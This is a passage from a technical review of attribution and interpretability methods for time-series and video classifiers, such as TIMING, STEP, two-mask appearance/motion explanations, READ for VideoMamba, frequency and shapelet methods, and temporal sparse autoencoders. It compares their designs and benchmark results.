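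Keeping segments intact can also create jumps. If TIMING keeps the third and fourth heart rates, the series halfway along the path is 45, 46, 94, 96, 49. This is closer to the original than the uniformly scaled series, 45, 46, 47, 48, 49, in that fewer readings have changed, but it introduces two sudden jumps. The jumps are smaller if the data are standardised so that zero is the average. The paper reports no measurement of which path stays closer to real data.

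The main test of the partial path compared it with the two simpler versions on a GRU that predicts deaths from 48 hours of intensive-care data. It again measured the total change in the prediction as the 50 highest-scored readings were removed one at a time.

| Method | Removed readings set to zero | Removed readings set to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 0.172 |
| RandIG, best setting | 0.354 | 0.175 |
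| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.177 |

When the test replaced removed readings with zeros, as the method itself does, random masks improved the result by 0.012 and keeping whole segments added another 0.012. When the test used averages instead, the total gain fell to 0.005. The standard errors were about 0.02 and 0.01, though some of that variation comes from differences between training runs that affect all the methods alike. The effect was much bigger on the boiler data, where TIMING scored 1.58 and integrated gradients scored 0.75, and TIMING kept a clear lead there with averages too. On the artificial data with switching variables, TIMING was hardly better than integrated gradients at finding the planted cells.

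The length of the segments matters more than their number. With ten segments of 1 to 10 hours, TIMING scored 0.345 on the intensive-care data, almost the same as integrated gradients. Ten segments of 10 to 48 hours scored 0.356, close to the 0.358 from a hundred segments of exactly 10 hours. The best setting used 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours. The records are 48 hours long, so the longest of these segments keep a variable's entire history. Part of the benefit may therefore come from leaving whole variables untouched rather than from preserving local patterns in time.

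## Separating appearance from motion in video

In video, the choice of filler also determines what kind of evidence an explanation method removes. Blurring part of a frame removes detail but can leave movement visible, while repeating one frame removes movement but keeps the detail. A single heat map over a clip does not separate the contribution of detail from that of movement.

Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli illustrate the problem in *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) with a kitchen robot that has to recognise the action "put down plate". Its classifier might recognise the plate and guess the action, or recognise the lowering movement and guess the object. As an illustration, take one classifier that outputs 1 if it detects a plate and another that outputs 1 if it detects something moving downwards:

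| Input | Plate detector | Lowering detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original clip | 1 | 1 |
| Area around the plate covered in every frame | 0 | 0 |
| One frame repeated throughout | 1 | 0 |
| A book lowered in the same way | 0 | 1 |

Covering the plate has the same effect on both classifiers, so an occlusion map highlights the same area for both. But the plate detector fails when a hand hides the plate, and the lowering detector fails when someone puts down a book. Only the last two rows show this difference between the classifiers.

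### Subtracting a still clip

An early attempt to separate the two kinds of evidence used the approach in the third row of the table. Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, explained a 3D convolutional network's output for a 16-frame clip using deep Taylor decomposition, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. For each frame, they then made a still clip of the same length by repeating the frame, and explained the network's output for the same class. Because a still clip contains no movement, they treated its map as the frame's spatial relevance. They subtracted it from the original map and called the remainder temporal relevance.

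In a clip of a man doing pull-ups, the original map highlighted most of the scene, especially edges. After the subtraction, most of the positive relevance was on the man's head and torso, at the top and bottom of the movement. The background, the metal frame and the video's watermark had negative scores.

The metal frame's negative score means only that the frame received more relevance in the still clip than in the original, not that it counted against "pull-ups". Relevance propagation divides up the network's whole output, and a still clip has no movement to receive a share. Suppose the original clip's output gives 4 units to the metal frame and 6 to the man, while the still clip's smaller output gives them 5 and 3. Subtracting the still clip's scores from the original's leaves −1 for the metal frame and 3 for the man.

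The network also stopped predicting pull-ups when it received still clips. For the four frames shown in the paper, it predicted wall push-ups once, a golf swing once and a clean and jerk twice. The spatial maps therefore explain a class that the network no longer predicted. This is one reason Hiley and colleagues called their method an approximation.

### Selective relevance

A year later, Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*, listed three faults in the subtraction method. The negative scores showed that the method did not divide relevance accurately, the still clips were unlike anything the network had seen in training, and the computation required grew with the number of frames.

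Their replacement, selective relevance, needs only the original map $R$. It measures how quickly the relevance of each pixel changes over time with a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, applied along the time axis. It keeps the pixels where this change, $G$, exceeds a threshold of $n$ standard deviations:

$$R^{\text{selective}}_{t,p}=\begin{cases}R_{t,p} & \text{if } G_{t,p}>n\sigma\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

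The filter runs on the map rather than on the video, so a moving object does not pass the threshold if the network doesn't use it. The filter adds at most about a millisecond to the original explanation's runtime.

However, relevance can change over time even when a network doesn't use motion. If a plate slides across the picture, a plate detector's relevance map follows it. A pixel on the plate's path might have relevance 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 over five frames, and selective relevance would count that sharp change as motion. Conversely, a network that recognises stirring from the movement of a spoon might give one small area a steady relevance of 5, which the filter would discard.

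Hiley and colleagues tested the method on 1,010 videos from UCF-101, a collection of sports and everyday activities, with a threshold of four standard deviations. They measured what share of the highlighted pixels were moving according to optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves between frames. The filter raised this share from 28% to 41% for deep Taylor decomposition and from 28% to 36% for Grad-CAM. This shows that the filter selects moving things, but it doesn't show what the network uses, because optical flow describes only the video.

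The filter kept only 10.5% of the total relevance for deep Taylor decomposition and 2.6% for Grad-CAM. Hiley and colleagues concluded that the network relied heavily on static context. They may be right, but a threshold of four standard deviations would discard most of almost any map. Grad-CAM's result also reflects its coarse resolution, since the layer it used had only two positions in time, each covering eight frames. Combining Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, a sharper gradient method, raised the share kept to 37%. The estimate of the network's bias therefore depends heavily on the explanation method.

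### Relevance between frames

Fan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models*, measured how far information travels between frames. Many action-recognition networks make a prediction at each frame position and average these predictions. Fan and colleagues used relevance propagation to compute a score $a_{ij}$ for the relevance of each input frame $j$ to the prediction at each position $i$. They defined the temporal relevance of position $i$ as the length of the shortest unbroken stretch of frames around it that contains 97.5% of the relevance for that position's prediction.

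I3D is a 3D convolutional network, while TAM mixes information across frames in a separate step that takes less computation. With 16 frames from Something-Something V2, whose classes depend strongly on movement, the average stretch was 8.2 frames for I3D and 7.3 for TAM. On Kinetics-400, where the action can often be recognized from the scene, the figures were 6.6 and 4.9. TAM was slightly more accurate on both datasets.

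Across 15 networks, the correlation between temporal relevance and accuracy was close to zero. Widening TAM's temporal filters from three frames to seven increased the average stretch from 8.0 to 13.4 frames on a smaller version of Something-Something, while accuracy fell from 68.6% to 68.1%. Giving the networks more frames did not lengthen the stretch much. Going from 8 to 32 frames added only about two frames to I3D's average stretch on Kinetics, so the stretch covered a smaller fraction of the clip.

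To check these results, Fan and colleagues limited each prediction to a window of frames and filled the rest of the clip with copies of the frames at the window's edges. Accuracy levelled off at a window of about 8 frames on Kinetics and 10 on Something-Something, which supports their estimates. They suspected that averaging the predictions already gave the networks enough information about the whole clip. When they retrained a network to average fewer positions, its temporal relevance increased, as this explanation implies.

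None of this shows that motion is unimportant for accuracy. Temporal relevance measures the distance over which frames influence a prediction, not the kind of evidence they supply. A network that looks for a plate in every frame has long temporal relevance without using motion, while one that measures speed may need only two neighbouring frames.

### A single mask over space and time

Perturbation methods test which parts of a clip a network relies on by changing the clip. Extremal perturbation, which Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi designed for images in 2019, searches for the mask of a fixed size that best preserves the class score when everything outside it is blurred. Repeating the search at different sizes finds the smallest mask that keeps the score above a chosen level. Dynamask, described above, uses the same kind of size penalty for time series.

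*Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to video as Spatio-Temporal Extremal Perturbation (STEP). STEP sets one size limit for the whole clip, so the mask can cover a large area in one frame and nothing in another. An unconstrained search can find scattered pixels that happen to trigger the network, much as adversarial images do. To prevent this, STEP averages the mask over small ellipsoids, 11 pixels wide and seven frames long, and pushes the highest averages towards 1. The mask then forms compact blobs that can move and change shape. STEP does not simply penalise differences between frames, because that tends to produce the same mask in every frame.

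STEP works with many kinds of network, but it can't separate the effect of the plate's appearance from the effect of its descent. The mask covers an area in particular frames because blurring that area in those frames lowers the score. Blurring the plate both hides its shape and weakens the edges that reveal its movement, and the mask records only the combined effect. The journal version, *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021), also warns that different variants of the same objective test ranked the methods differently.

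### Two masks and two kinds of removal

Vasu and colleagues use separate masks for appearance and motion, and each mask removes information in a different way. The appearance mask $M_a$ has a value for every pixel of every frame, and the motion mask $M_m$ has one value per frame. The method leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts both masks together over 500 steps of gradient descent.

Like STEP's mask, the appearance mask keeps the pixels inside it sharp and replaces those outside with a heavily blurred copy. The motion mask then keeps the frames where its value is above 0.5 and replaces each of the rest with the nearest kept frame, including its blurring. In one clip of someone pouring water, with frames numbered 0 to 7, the mask kept frames 3 and 6, so the classifier received frames 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6, 6, 6. Choosing a replacement frame is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient,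 so the method uses the actual choice when it runs the classifier and a smooth approximation when it calculates gradients.

Vasu and colleagues argue that other replacements would cause more trouble because blank frames look unfamiliar, blended frames show double images, and shuffled frames create movements that never happened. Freezing stops motion only within each block of copies, although they describe it as a complete halt. In the pouring clip, one jump remains, from frame 3 to frame 6, which packs three frames of movement into a single step.

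Many first-person kitchen data sets label each clip with a verb and a noun, and classifiers trained on them have a separate output for each. The method looks for masks that keep both predictions likely, by minimising

$$-\log p_{\text{noun}}-\log p_{\text{verb}}$$

plus penalties on the masks. The noun output is meant to guide the appearance mask and the verb output the motion mask. One penalty encourages smooth shapes in the same way as STEP. Another limits the masks' size, but unlike the penalty in STEP and Dynamask, it applies only when a mask is too large. With a limit of two cells out of four, the mask (0.9, 0, 0, 0) would have a penalty of 1.01 under the older rule, mostly for leaving the second cell unused. Under the new rule its penalty is zero, so a mask can be as small as the evidence allows.

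The separation penalty deals with pixels that the classifier never receives:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sep}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-M_{m,t}\big)\,\bar M_{a,t}$$

Here $T$ is the number of frames, and $\bar M_{a,t}$ is the average value of the appearance mask in frame $t$. If the motion mask discards frame 0, a copy of another frame takes its place, and anything the appearance mask highlights in frame 0 has no effect. The penalty removes these highlights by confining the appearance mask to frames that the motion mask keeps, so despite its name, it ties the two masks together. A plate that is visible throughout the clip may therefore be highlighted in only two frames.

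Something-Something V2 has classes such as "pushing something from left to right", which do not divide into a verb and a noun. For classifiers with a single output, the method uses optical flow instead. It adds a penalty, equal to one minus the cosine similarity between the motion mask and the amount of movement in each frame, so that the mask favours frames with a lot of movement. The mask then partly reflects movement in the video rather than the classifier's behaviour. Checking selective relevance against optical flow had the same weakness.

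This penalty has a large effect. In a test on 50 clips, the motion mask's correlation with the amount of movement was 0.37 with the penalty and −0.21 without it. With the penalty, the mask also kept more frames (67% compared with 38%) and preserved the prediction in more clips (47% compared with 18%). Without the penalty, the method tended slightly to select frames with less movement, so the mask is not neutral evidence of when motion mattered.

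### Testing each mask separately

Vasu and colleagues run separate deletion and insertion tests for the two masks, whereas an ordinary test tracks a single output. To test the appearance mask, they blur or restore pixels in the order it gives, keep the discarded frames frozen, and track the noun output. To test the motion mask, they freeze or restore frames in the order it gives and track the verb output. They also add a motion mask to STEP and extremal perturbation, since neither method has one.

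The table shows results for EPIC-Kitchens-55, a collection of first-person kitchen videos. The classifier was TSM, which processes frames separately but passes part of each frame's features to its neighbours. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Method | Appearance deletion | Motion deletion | Motion insertion | Pixels kept | Frames kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two masks | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 10.3% | 24.5% |
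| Extremal perturbation with motion mask | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 50.0% | 61.5% |
| STEP with motion mask | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 70.2% | 89.8% |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.18 | – | – | 50.4% | all |
| STEP | 0.23 | – | – | 66.1% | all |
| Single mask, otherwise the same method | 0.22 | – | – | 21.1% | all |

The two-mask method had the best deletion scores and by far the smallest masks. It kept about two of the eight frames and, if all the highlighted pixels were in those frames, roughly 42% of each. Given only what the masks kept, the classifier still predicted the same noun or verb in 97–98% of clips. With TimeSformer, a video transformer, the method had a narrower lead in motion deletion, scoring 0.25 compared with 0.37 for extremal perturbation.

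A further test removes the contents of the mask and counts how often the prediction changes. On motion, the two-mask method did better here, changing the prediction for 62% of clips, compared with 21% for STEP with a motion mask. On appearance, it changed 44% of predictions and STEP with a motion mask changed 87%. The paper's conclusion also claims that the two-mask method did best on both motion and appearance in this test, but the appearance result doesn't support that. STEP did have an advantage on appearance, because its mask covered seven times as many pixels and removing it left little to recognise.

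The large gap in motion deletion may not be entirely due to motion. The test starts from a clip that is blurred everywhere outside the appearance mask. The separation penalty empties this mask in discarded frames, so those frames are almost completely blurred. When the test freezes a kept frame, it can therefore replace a sharp hand and plate with a copy of a blurred frame. The verb score may then fall because the objects have disappeared, not because they have stopped moving. STEP's mask leaves most pixels sharp in most frames, so its frozen copies still show the objects.

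An experiment on EGTEA Gaze+, a smaller first-person cooking data set, is consistent with this explanation. Adding the separation penalty to a simpler version of the method lowered motion deletion from 0.48 to 0.08, although the penalty acts on how the appearance mask uses discarded frames. Freezing frames in an unblurred clip would give a cleaner measure of motion.

### Where the two masks fall short

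The motion masks did worst on Something-Something V2, the data set that depends most on movement. With TSM, they kept 22% of the frames and preserved the prediction in only 13% of clips. STEP with a motion mask preserved it in 93% of clips, but kept 87% of the frames. The two-mask method's motion deletion score was still much better than extremal perturbation's, at 0.11 compared with 0.39 (lower is better). Removing the frames the masks selected damaged the prediction, but those frames alone were rarely enough to preserve it.

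A collapsed mask can produce a low deletion score. When Vasu and colleagues weakened the separation penalty on this data set, motion deletion fell to 0.03, but motion insertion was only 0.04 and the mask preserved the prediction in 4% of clips. They warn that a low deletion score alone is not evidence of a good explanation.

The masks also do not separate the classifier's two outputs as cleanly as the design suggests. On 200 EGTEA clips, Vasu and colleagues measured how strongly each output influenced each mask at the end of the search. In the median clip, the verb output influenced the appearance mask 85% as strongly as the noun output did, and the noun output influenced the motion mask 1.23 times as strongly as the verb output did. Replacing the two outputs with one combined score made motion deletion only slightly worse, from 0.23 to 0.29. The names "appearance" and "motion" therefore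 describe the two kinds of removal more reliably than they describe what the classifier has learned.

Vasu and colleagues suggest using the masks to look for shortcuts. They grouped 200 EGTEA clips by predicted verb and looked for verbs with high confidence and few kept frames. "Wash" ranked first, with an average of 0.8 of eight frames kept and a confidence of about 90%. The classifier may recognise washing from a sink and running water rather than from the movement of the hands.

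The result covers only five clips, and an average below one means that the mask kept no frame in at least one of them. With no kept frame to copy, each frame would, under the published formula, take the content of whichever frame has the best combination of closeness and mask value, even if that value is tiny. If the mask values are similar, this is usually a neighbouring frame, so much of the original movement survives. An empty motion mask therefore may not mean that the classifier managed without movement. Vasu and colleagues present "wash" as a hypothesis and propose testing it directly by freezing the whole clip on its most informative frame and checking whether the prediction holds.

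All the clips in these experiments had eight frames, spread evenly over the action. The method cannot show whether a model relies on movement between the sampled frames, and Vasu and colleagues consider it unsuitable for interactions that last longer than eight frames.

### Are frozen frames a fair test?

Six years earlier, Price and Damen had advised against this kind of replacement, warning that clips with duplicated frames are out-of-distribution and can make action-recognition networks respond uncharacteristically. They compute their Element Shapley Values by leaving frames out instead.

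The earlier experiments in this section give mixed evidence on whether duplicated frames disrupt a network. The network that classified a still clip of a pull-up as a golf swing may have lacked the movement it needed, or it may have reacted to a kind of clip it hadn't been trained on. But Fan and colleagues filled up to half of a 16-frame Kinetics clip with copies and lost little accuracy, while blank frames gave worse results. Duplicated frames are therefore not always disruptive. However, each prediction in that experiment still had a run of ordinary frames around it, whereas the two-mask method often leaves only two distinct frames in the clip.

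Testing actions that people can identify from a single photograph could help separate the two explanations. If freezing also ruins the predictions for these actions, the frozen input itself is probably the cause. If it ruins only the predictions that need movement, the motion mask is more credible.

### Reading relevance from the model's own scan

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, avoid altered clips altogether. Their method explains VideoMamba, a state-space model, which processes a video's tokens one after another and stores what it needs in a state of fixed size. At each step the model keeps part of the old state and adds something from the new token. Once a clip has passed through, the proportions it kept are known numbers, and the final state is a plain sum with one term for each token:

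$$h_{\text{end}}=\sum_s\Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{\text{end}}a_r\Big)\,b_s\,u_s$$

Here $u_s$ is the input at step $s$, $b_s$ controls how much of it enters the state, and $a_r$ is the proportion of the state that survives step $r$. If half the state survives each step and the inputs are 4, 2 and 6, the final state is 1 + 1 + 6 = 8, and three quarters of it comes from the latest input.

READ calculates these terms in every layer, measures how far each one moves the output towards the chosen class and adds up the results. It also corrects for a filter that mixes neighbouring tokens before the scan, and it lowers a token's score if its contributions largely cancel out. The breakdown of the state is exact within a layer, but READ only approximates the effect on the final output because it ignores how later layers transform the results of earlier ones.

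The method runs the model once and passes no gradients back through it. A version that processes one layer at a time needs 0.06 gigabytes of extra memory, compared with 7 gigabytes for an optimised version of MambaLRP, which adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba models.

VideoMamba scans each clip in both directions, and the classifier uses information from the end of the backward scan. That scan processes the first frame last, so the first frame's contribution has faded least. Other attribution methods tend to reproduce this pattern in their scores. Among 300 Kinetics clips, the first of 16 frames scored highest in 67% of clips with MambaLRP and 87% with Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. READ reduced this to 28%, still well above the 6% expected by chance. On Something-Something V2 and the instructional videos of the COIN data set, READ scored the first frame highest no more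 often than expected by chance.

READ's maps were not the most faithful overall. Trędowicz and colleagues subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better:

| Data set | Whole frames: READ | Whole frames: MambaLRP | Regions within frames: READ | Regions within frames: MambaLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something V2 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.364 | 0.451 |
| Kinetics-400 | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.433 | 0.536 |
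| COIN | 0.298 | 0.253 | 0.467 | 0.564 |

READ was better at ranking frames on COIN and marginally better on Kinetics, while MambaLRP was better at locating regions on all three datasets. COIN's annotators marked when each step of a procedure took place. READ's top frame fell inside the marked step in 53–59% of clips, depending on model size, compared with 44–52% for random scores.

READ also holds each layer's gate fixed. The gate is a set of numbers that multiplies the result of the scan, letting some features through and suppressing others. Trędowicz and colleagues ran one clip through the model with the gates from another clip, and the model predicted the other clip's class in about 90% of 40 pairs on each of two data sets. Transplanting the scan's settings almost never had this effect. They take this as support for READ, which uses the gate's real values when it scores the tokens. But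 those values also depend on the video, and READ does not trace them back to the frames that produced them.

The result is a single map, and READ scores each frame by averaging that map and adjusting for the frame's position in the scan. If VideoMamba recognised "put down plate", the tokens showing the plate could get high scores whether the model had used the plate's shape or its downward movement.

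## Explanations in terms of shapes, frequencies and concepts

Some patterns extend over many time steps, such as a rhythm or slope in a time series, or over many pixels and frames, such as the lowering of a plate in a video. A method that can only score single steps has to spread the credit for such a pattern over many of them.

Suppose an eight-step recording is the sum of a slow wave that completes one cycle and a fast wave that completes two. A model ignores the slow wave and outputs the squared height of the fast wave, which is 1 here. The last row of the table gives the integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

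| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 | Step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wave | 2 | 1.4 | 0 | −1.4 | −2 | −1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Fast wave | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Recording | 3 | 1.4 | −1 | −1.4 | −1 | −1.4 | −1 | 1.4 |
| Score | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The fast wave is equally strong throughout, but step 1's score is three times step 3's, and step 5 seems to count against the output. These differences come entirely from the slow wave, which the model doesn't use. A reader couldn't tell from the scores that the model measures a frequency.

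### Frequencies

A Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of waves, one for each frequency, and the inverse transform turns the waves back into the original series. In 2023, Vielhaben and colleagues placed the transform and its inverse in front of a trained model, and called the added steps virtual inspection layers. The model still receives the same series and gives the same output, but an attribution method can now score how much each frequency contributes to that output.

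Their method, DFT-LRP, first uses layer-wise relevance propagation to score the readings. It then goes one step further back and divides each reading's score among the waves, in proportion to what each one supplied. If wave $k$ supplies the amount $s_{k,n}$ to reading $x_n$, and that reading has the score $R_n$, the score of the wave is

$$R_k=\sum_n \frac{s_{k,n}}{x_n}\,R_n$$

Dividing the integrated gradients in the table in the same way gives scores that describe the model correctly. At step 1 the fast wave supplies 1 of the 3 units, so it gets a third of 0.75, or 0.25. It gets another 0.25 at each of steps 3, 5 and 7, for a total of 1. The slow wave gets 0.5 at step 1 and −0.5 at step 5, for a total of 0.

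If the model instead measured the total energy of the recording, scaled to give an output of 1, the slow wave would get 0.8 and the fast wave 0.2. The scores differ between the two models only because the recording contains both waves. In a recording of the fast wave alone, that wave would get all the credit, so the frequency scores would be the same for both models. The method also calculates the frequency scores from the scores of the readings, so any mistake in the readings' scores carries over.

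Each frequency score is a sum over the whole recording, so it can't show when the frequency mattered. The usual remedy is to transform one short window at a time. For a window of $m$ readings that starts at step $i$, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, give the energy at frequency $f$ as

$$S_{i,f}=\frac1m\left|\sum_{l=0}^{m-1}x_{i+l}\,e^{-j2\pi fl/m}\right|^2$$

where $j$ is the square root of −1. Shorter windows locate an event more precisely but blur the frequencies. With 100 readings per second, a window of one second separates frequencies that are 1 hertz apart, while a window of a tenth of a second separates only those at least 10 hertz apart.

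Scores for a whole recording also leave out order. Playing a rising tone backwards turns it into a falling tone but leaves the strength of every frequency unchanged. For the rising tone, scores for separate time windows would show that low frequencies mattered early and high ones late, but only a test that reorders the windows would show whether the model's output depended on that order.

### Shapes

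A shapelet is a short stretch of a series whose shape helps to tell one class from another, such as a particular dip in a heartbeat. Ye and Keogh introduced the idea in 2009. Many classifiers describe a series by its distance from each shapelet $s_k$ at the place where the two match best:

$$d_k=\min_i\,\operatorname{dist}\big(x_{i:i+|s_k|},\,s_k\big)$$

The minimum distance measures how well the shape matches but not where the match occurs, so a classifier that receives only these distances has no information about the order of two shapes.

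Lee, Lee and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *INSHAPE* with artificial series that each contained two peaks, each 11 steps long. In one data set, an upward peak came before a downward peak in one class and after it in the other. Four shapelet-based classifiers were 52–53% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second data set, the peaks were 20 steps apart in one class and 50 in the other, and the same classifiers were 50–55% accurate.

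The failure follows from the formula, because Lee and colleagues fixed the shapelets at 11 steps and both classes contain the same two peaks. They note that longer shapelets, which cover both peaks at once, can reach perfect accuracy. Such a shapelet contains the order of the peaks but also the background between them, and a user can't tell which part mattered.

A method can also describe a series with a fixed vocabulary of simple shapes. *L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) uses rises and falls, each with a start time, duration and average slope, and local peaks and troughs, each with a time and value. To explain one prediction, it alters random segments of the series many times, runs the classifier on each version and groups similar shapes into clusters. It then fits a weighted linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the number of shapes in each cluster.

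L2GTX merges similar clusters from many series and selects a few series that together cover the most important clusters. It then summarizes each class, for example as a rise that starts at step 20 ± 3 and lasts 15 steps. The explanation can therefore include a slope and its duration, which a map of single cells can't show. But the linear model adds up the clusters separately, so the summary doesn't show whether the classifier depends on the order of a rise and a fall.

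### Segments in the context of a series

The meaning of a shape can depend on the rest of the recording. A spike in heart rate may be normal during exercise and alarming at rest. Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026), in *CoLaX*, designed their method for such cases. CoLaX explains an existing classifier without access to its internal layers, but first trains a helper network on the same classification task:

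1. One branch of the helper learns a small set of typical shapes and measures how closely each stretch of the series matches each shape.
2. The other branch summarises the whole series and compares it with a few learned types of context.
3. CoLaX uses the context to strengthen or weaken each match, and keeps the stretches where the result exceeds a threshold.
4. The remaining stretches become the players in a Shapley calculation. CoLaX replaces absent players with straight lines and runs the original classifier on each combination.

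The adjusted strength of shape $k$ at time $t$ is

$$A^{\text{ctx}}_{t,k}=w_k\,A_{t,k}\,(1+\alpha c_t)$$

where $A_{t,k}$ is the original match, $w_k$ is the weight of the shape in this particular series, $c_t$ measures how clearly that moment belongs to one of the learned contexts, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of this second adjustment.

CoLaX uses the context to choose which stretches to test, but their scores depend only on the classifier. If the helper overlooks a stretch, it stays in place throughout the calculation and scores zero, even if the classifier depends on it. Each time step again gets one score, the largest absolute Shapley value among the stretches that cover it, and the output doesn't include the context.

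Zhang and colleagues tested CoLaX on four artificial data sets with known answers. Its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) averaged 0.89, against 0.69 for ShapeX, an earlier method that also uses learned shapes as players but ignores the context. On heart recordings, the AUPR was 0.74 for CoLaX and 0.72 for ShapeX, but ShapeX did better on precision and recall measured separately.

The results on artificial data depend heavily on the context branch. The table gives the AUPR of altered versions of the method on two datasets whose classes differ in how often a pattern occurs. In MCC-H, the pattern also has a higher amplitude.

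| Version | MCC-E | MCC-H |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| No context branch | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Random context | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Random shapes | 0.89 | 0.81 |

When Zhang and colleagues gave each shape one fixed weight for all series, the average AUPR fell from 0.89 to 0.64, so adapting the weights to each series clearly helps. It is less clear that adaptive weights capture a change of meaning like the one between exercise and rest, because the classes in these datasets depend on the number or type of patterns, and the published description includes no trend that would reverse what a pattern means. On MCC-E, random shapes did almost as well as learned ones, so the method may mostly use the context to find the patterns.

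None of these tests involves order, and CoLaX, like other Shapley methods, can't show whether a classifier uses it.

### Models built to be interpretable

CoLaX explains an existing classifier, whereas INSHAPE and TimeSliver are themselves classifiers, designed to be easier to inspect. They explain only themselves, so a hospital would have to replace its current model to benefit from them.

INSHAPE first cuts each series where its statistical behaviour changes. A selector network then processes each segment separately to select which ones to keep. INSHAPE sets the rest of the series to zero, and a convolutional network classifies what remains. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on how much of the series is kept.

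The selected segments stay in their original places, so the predictor can use their order and spacing. The predictor's errors also train the selector, so it can learn to keep segments that are useful only in combination. INSHAPE's average accuracy was 84.1% on 128 single-variable data sets, compared with 78.2% for the best competitor that also relied only on selected segments. Its lead was small on 30 multivariate data sets, at 74.3% compared with 72.8%.

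Since everything else is zero, the predictor receives only the readings in the highlighted segments. But these segments are not very compact, as INSHAPE kept an average of 2.4 per series, covering 49% of the time steps. The choice of segments could also reveal the class by itself, much like the label leakage that Zheng and colleagues criticised in TimeX.

INSHAPE also doesn't show how its predictor, which is still an ordinary neural network, combines the segments. Two highlighted peaks would look the same whether the prediction depends on their order or only on their presence. A user could check by swapping the two segments and running the predictor again. The result would be easier to interpret than in an ordinary series, where a swap would also disrupt the surrounding signal.

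To describe a whole class, INSHAPE groups similar segments from many series and uses the centre of each group as a general shape. In one set of heart recordings, two classes share a shape near the start of the beat but usually differ in a later one. The general shapes keep most of the useful information. When Lee and colleagues replaced each segment with the nearest general shape, the average accuracy on 18 data sets was 81.5%, compared with 86.8% for the original segments.

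TimeSliver, the model of Pandey and colleagues, makes the contribution of each segment easier to calculate. It slides a window along the series and describes each segment $k$ in two ways. The number $Z_{k,i}$ is the fraction of the segment that a variable spends in value range $i$, such as "high", and $Q_{k,j}$ is a learned feature of the segment. TimeSliver multiplies the two and adds up the results over all segments:

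$$P_{ij}=\sum_k Z_{k,i}\,Q_{k,j}$$

A final linear layer turns these totals into a score for each class. A segment that is "high" half the time and has a feature value of 2 contributes 1 to the total, and one that is "high" all the time and has a value of 3 contributes 3. Every step after the features is a sum, so each class score is a sum of separate amounts, one per segment. The published attribution method rescales these amounts so that large readings do not dominate, and the resulting scores no longer add up to the output.

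Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that the totals lose the order of the segments, because a sum is the same in any order. They therefore add a position code to the series before TimeSliver computes the features, where doing so improves accuracy. The totals can then depend on order. For example, a rise could contribute minus its time and a fall could contribute plus its time. A rise at step 10 and a fall at step 30 would give a total of 20, while swapping the two times would give −20. But the explanation would still list one score for the rise and one for the fall, without showing that only the difference between their times matters.

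On four artificial data sets, TimeSliver's AUPR ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. The largest gain was on FreqSum, where it scored 0.94 and the next-best method scored 0.67. But on recordings of brain activity during sleep and of faulty machines, its lead over integrated gradients was at most 2% of the score. TimeSliver also explained its own predictions, while most of the other methods explained a convolutional network, so the comparison doesn't separate the quality of the explanations from differences between the models. The planted signals may influence TimeSliver more clearly than they influence the convolutional network.

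### Learned concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild its input from many features, only a few of which can be active at once. When the input is another model's internal activity, each feature tends to represent a recurring pattern in what that model computes, and people can try to name it.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't require a feature to cover a stretch of time. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, add this requirement. They arrange the internal activity of an intensive-care model in a grid of hours and variables and learn 1,280 features. Each feature has a short list of variables and four time windows, or islands, whose positions depend on the patient. A window with centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$ has the weight

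$$g(t)=\exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If the centre is at hour 30 and the width is two hours, the weight is 1 at hour 30, 0.61 at hour 32 and 0.01 at hour 36. So a feature might represent low blood pressure and a high dose of a drug that raises it, during a few hours of the second night.

These features show what the model represents, but the model may not use all of them to make predictions. Yeo and colleagues therefore train a second network, the selector, to choose the windows that matter for each patient. Training rewards the selector for choosing windows that preserve the prediction when kept alone and weaken it when removed.

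They tested the method on five models using two public databases of intensive-care records. The table gives the average change in the prediction after replacing the highest-scored readings with the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable, so higher is better. TSR stands for temporal saliency rescaling.

| Method | Transformer | Pretrained transformer | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
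| Temporal islands | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| TSR | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The islands did best on four models and badly on STraTS. Yeo and colleagues attribute the poor result to STraTS's internal activity not keeping the variables separate enough. Part of the islands' lead on the other models may come from the selector's training, which resembles the test because both favor removals that change the prediction.

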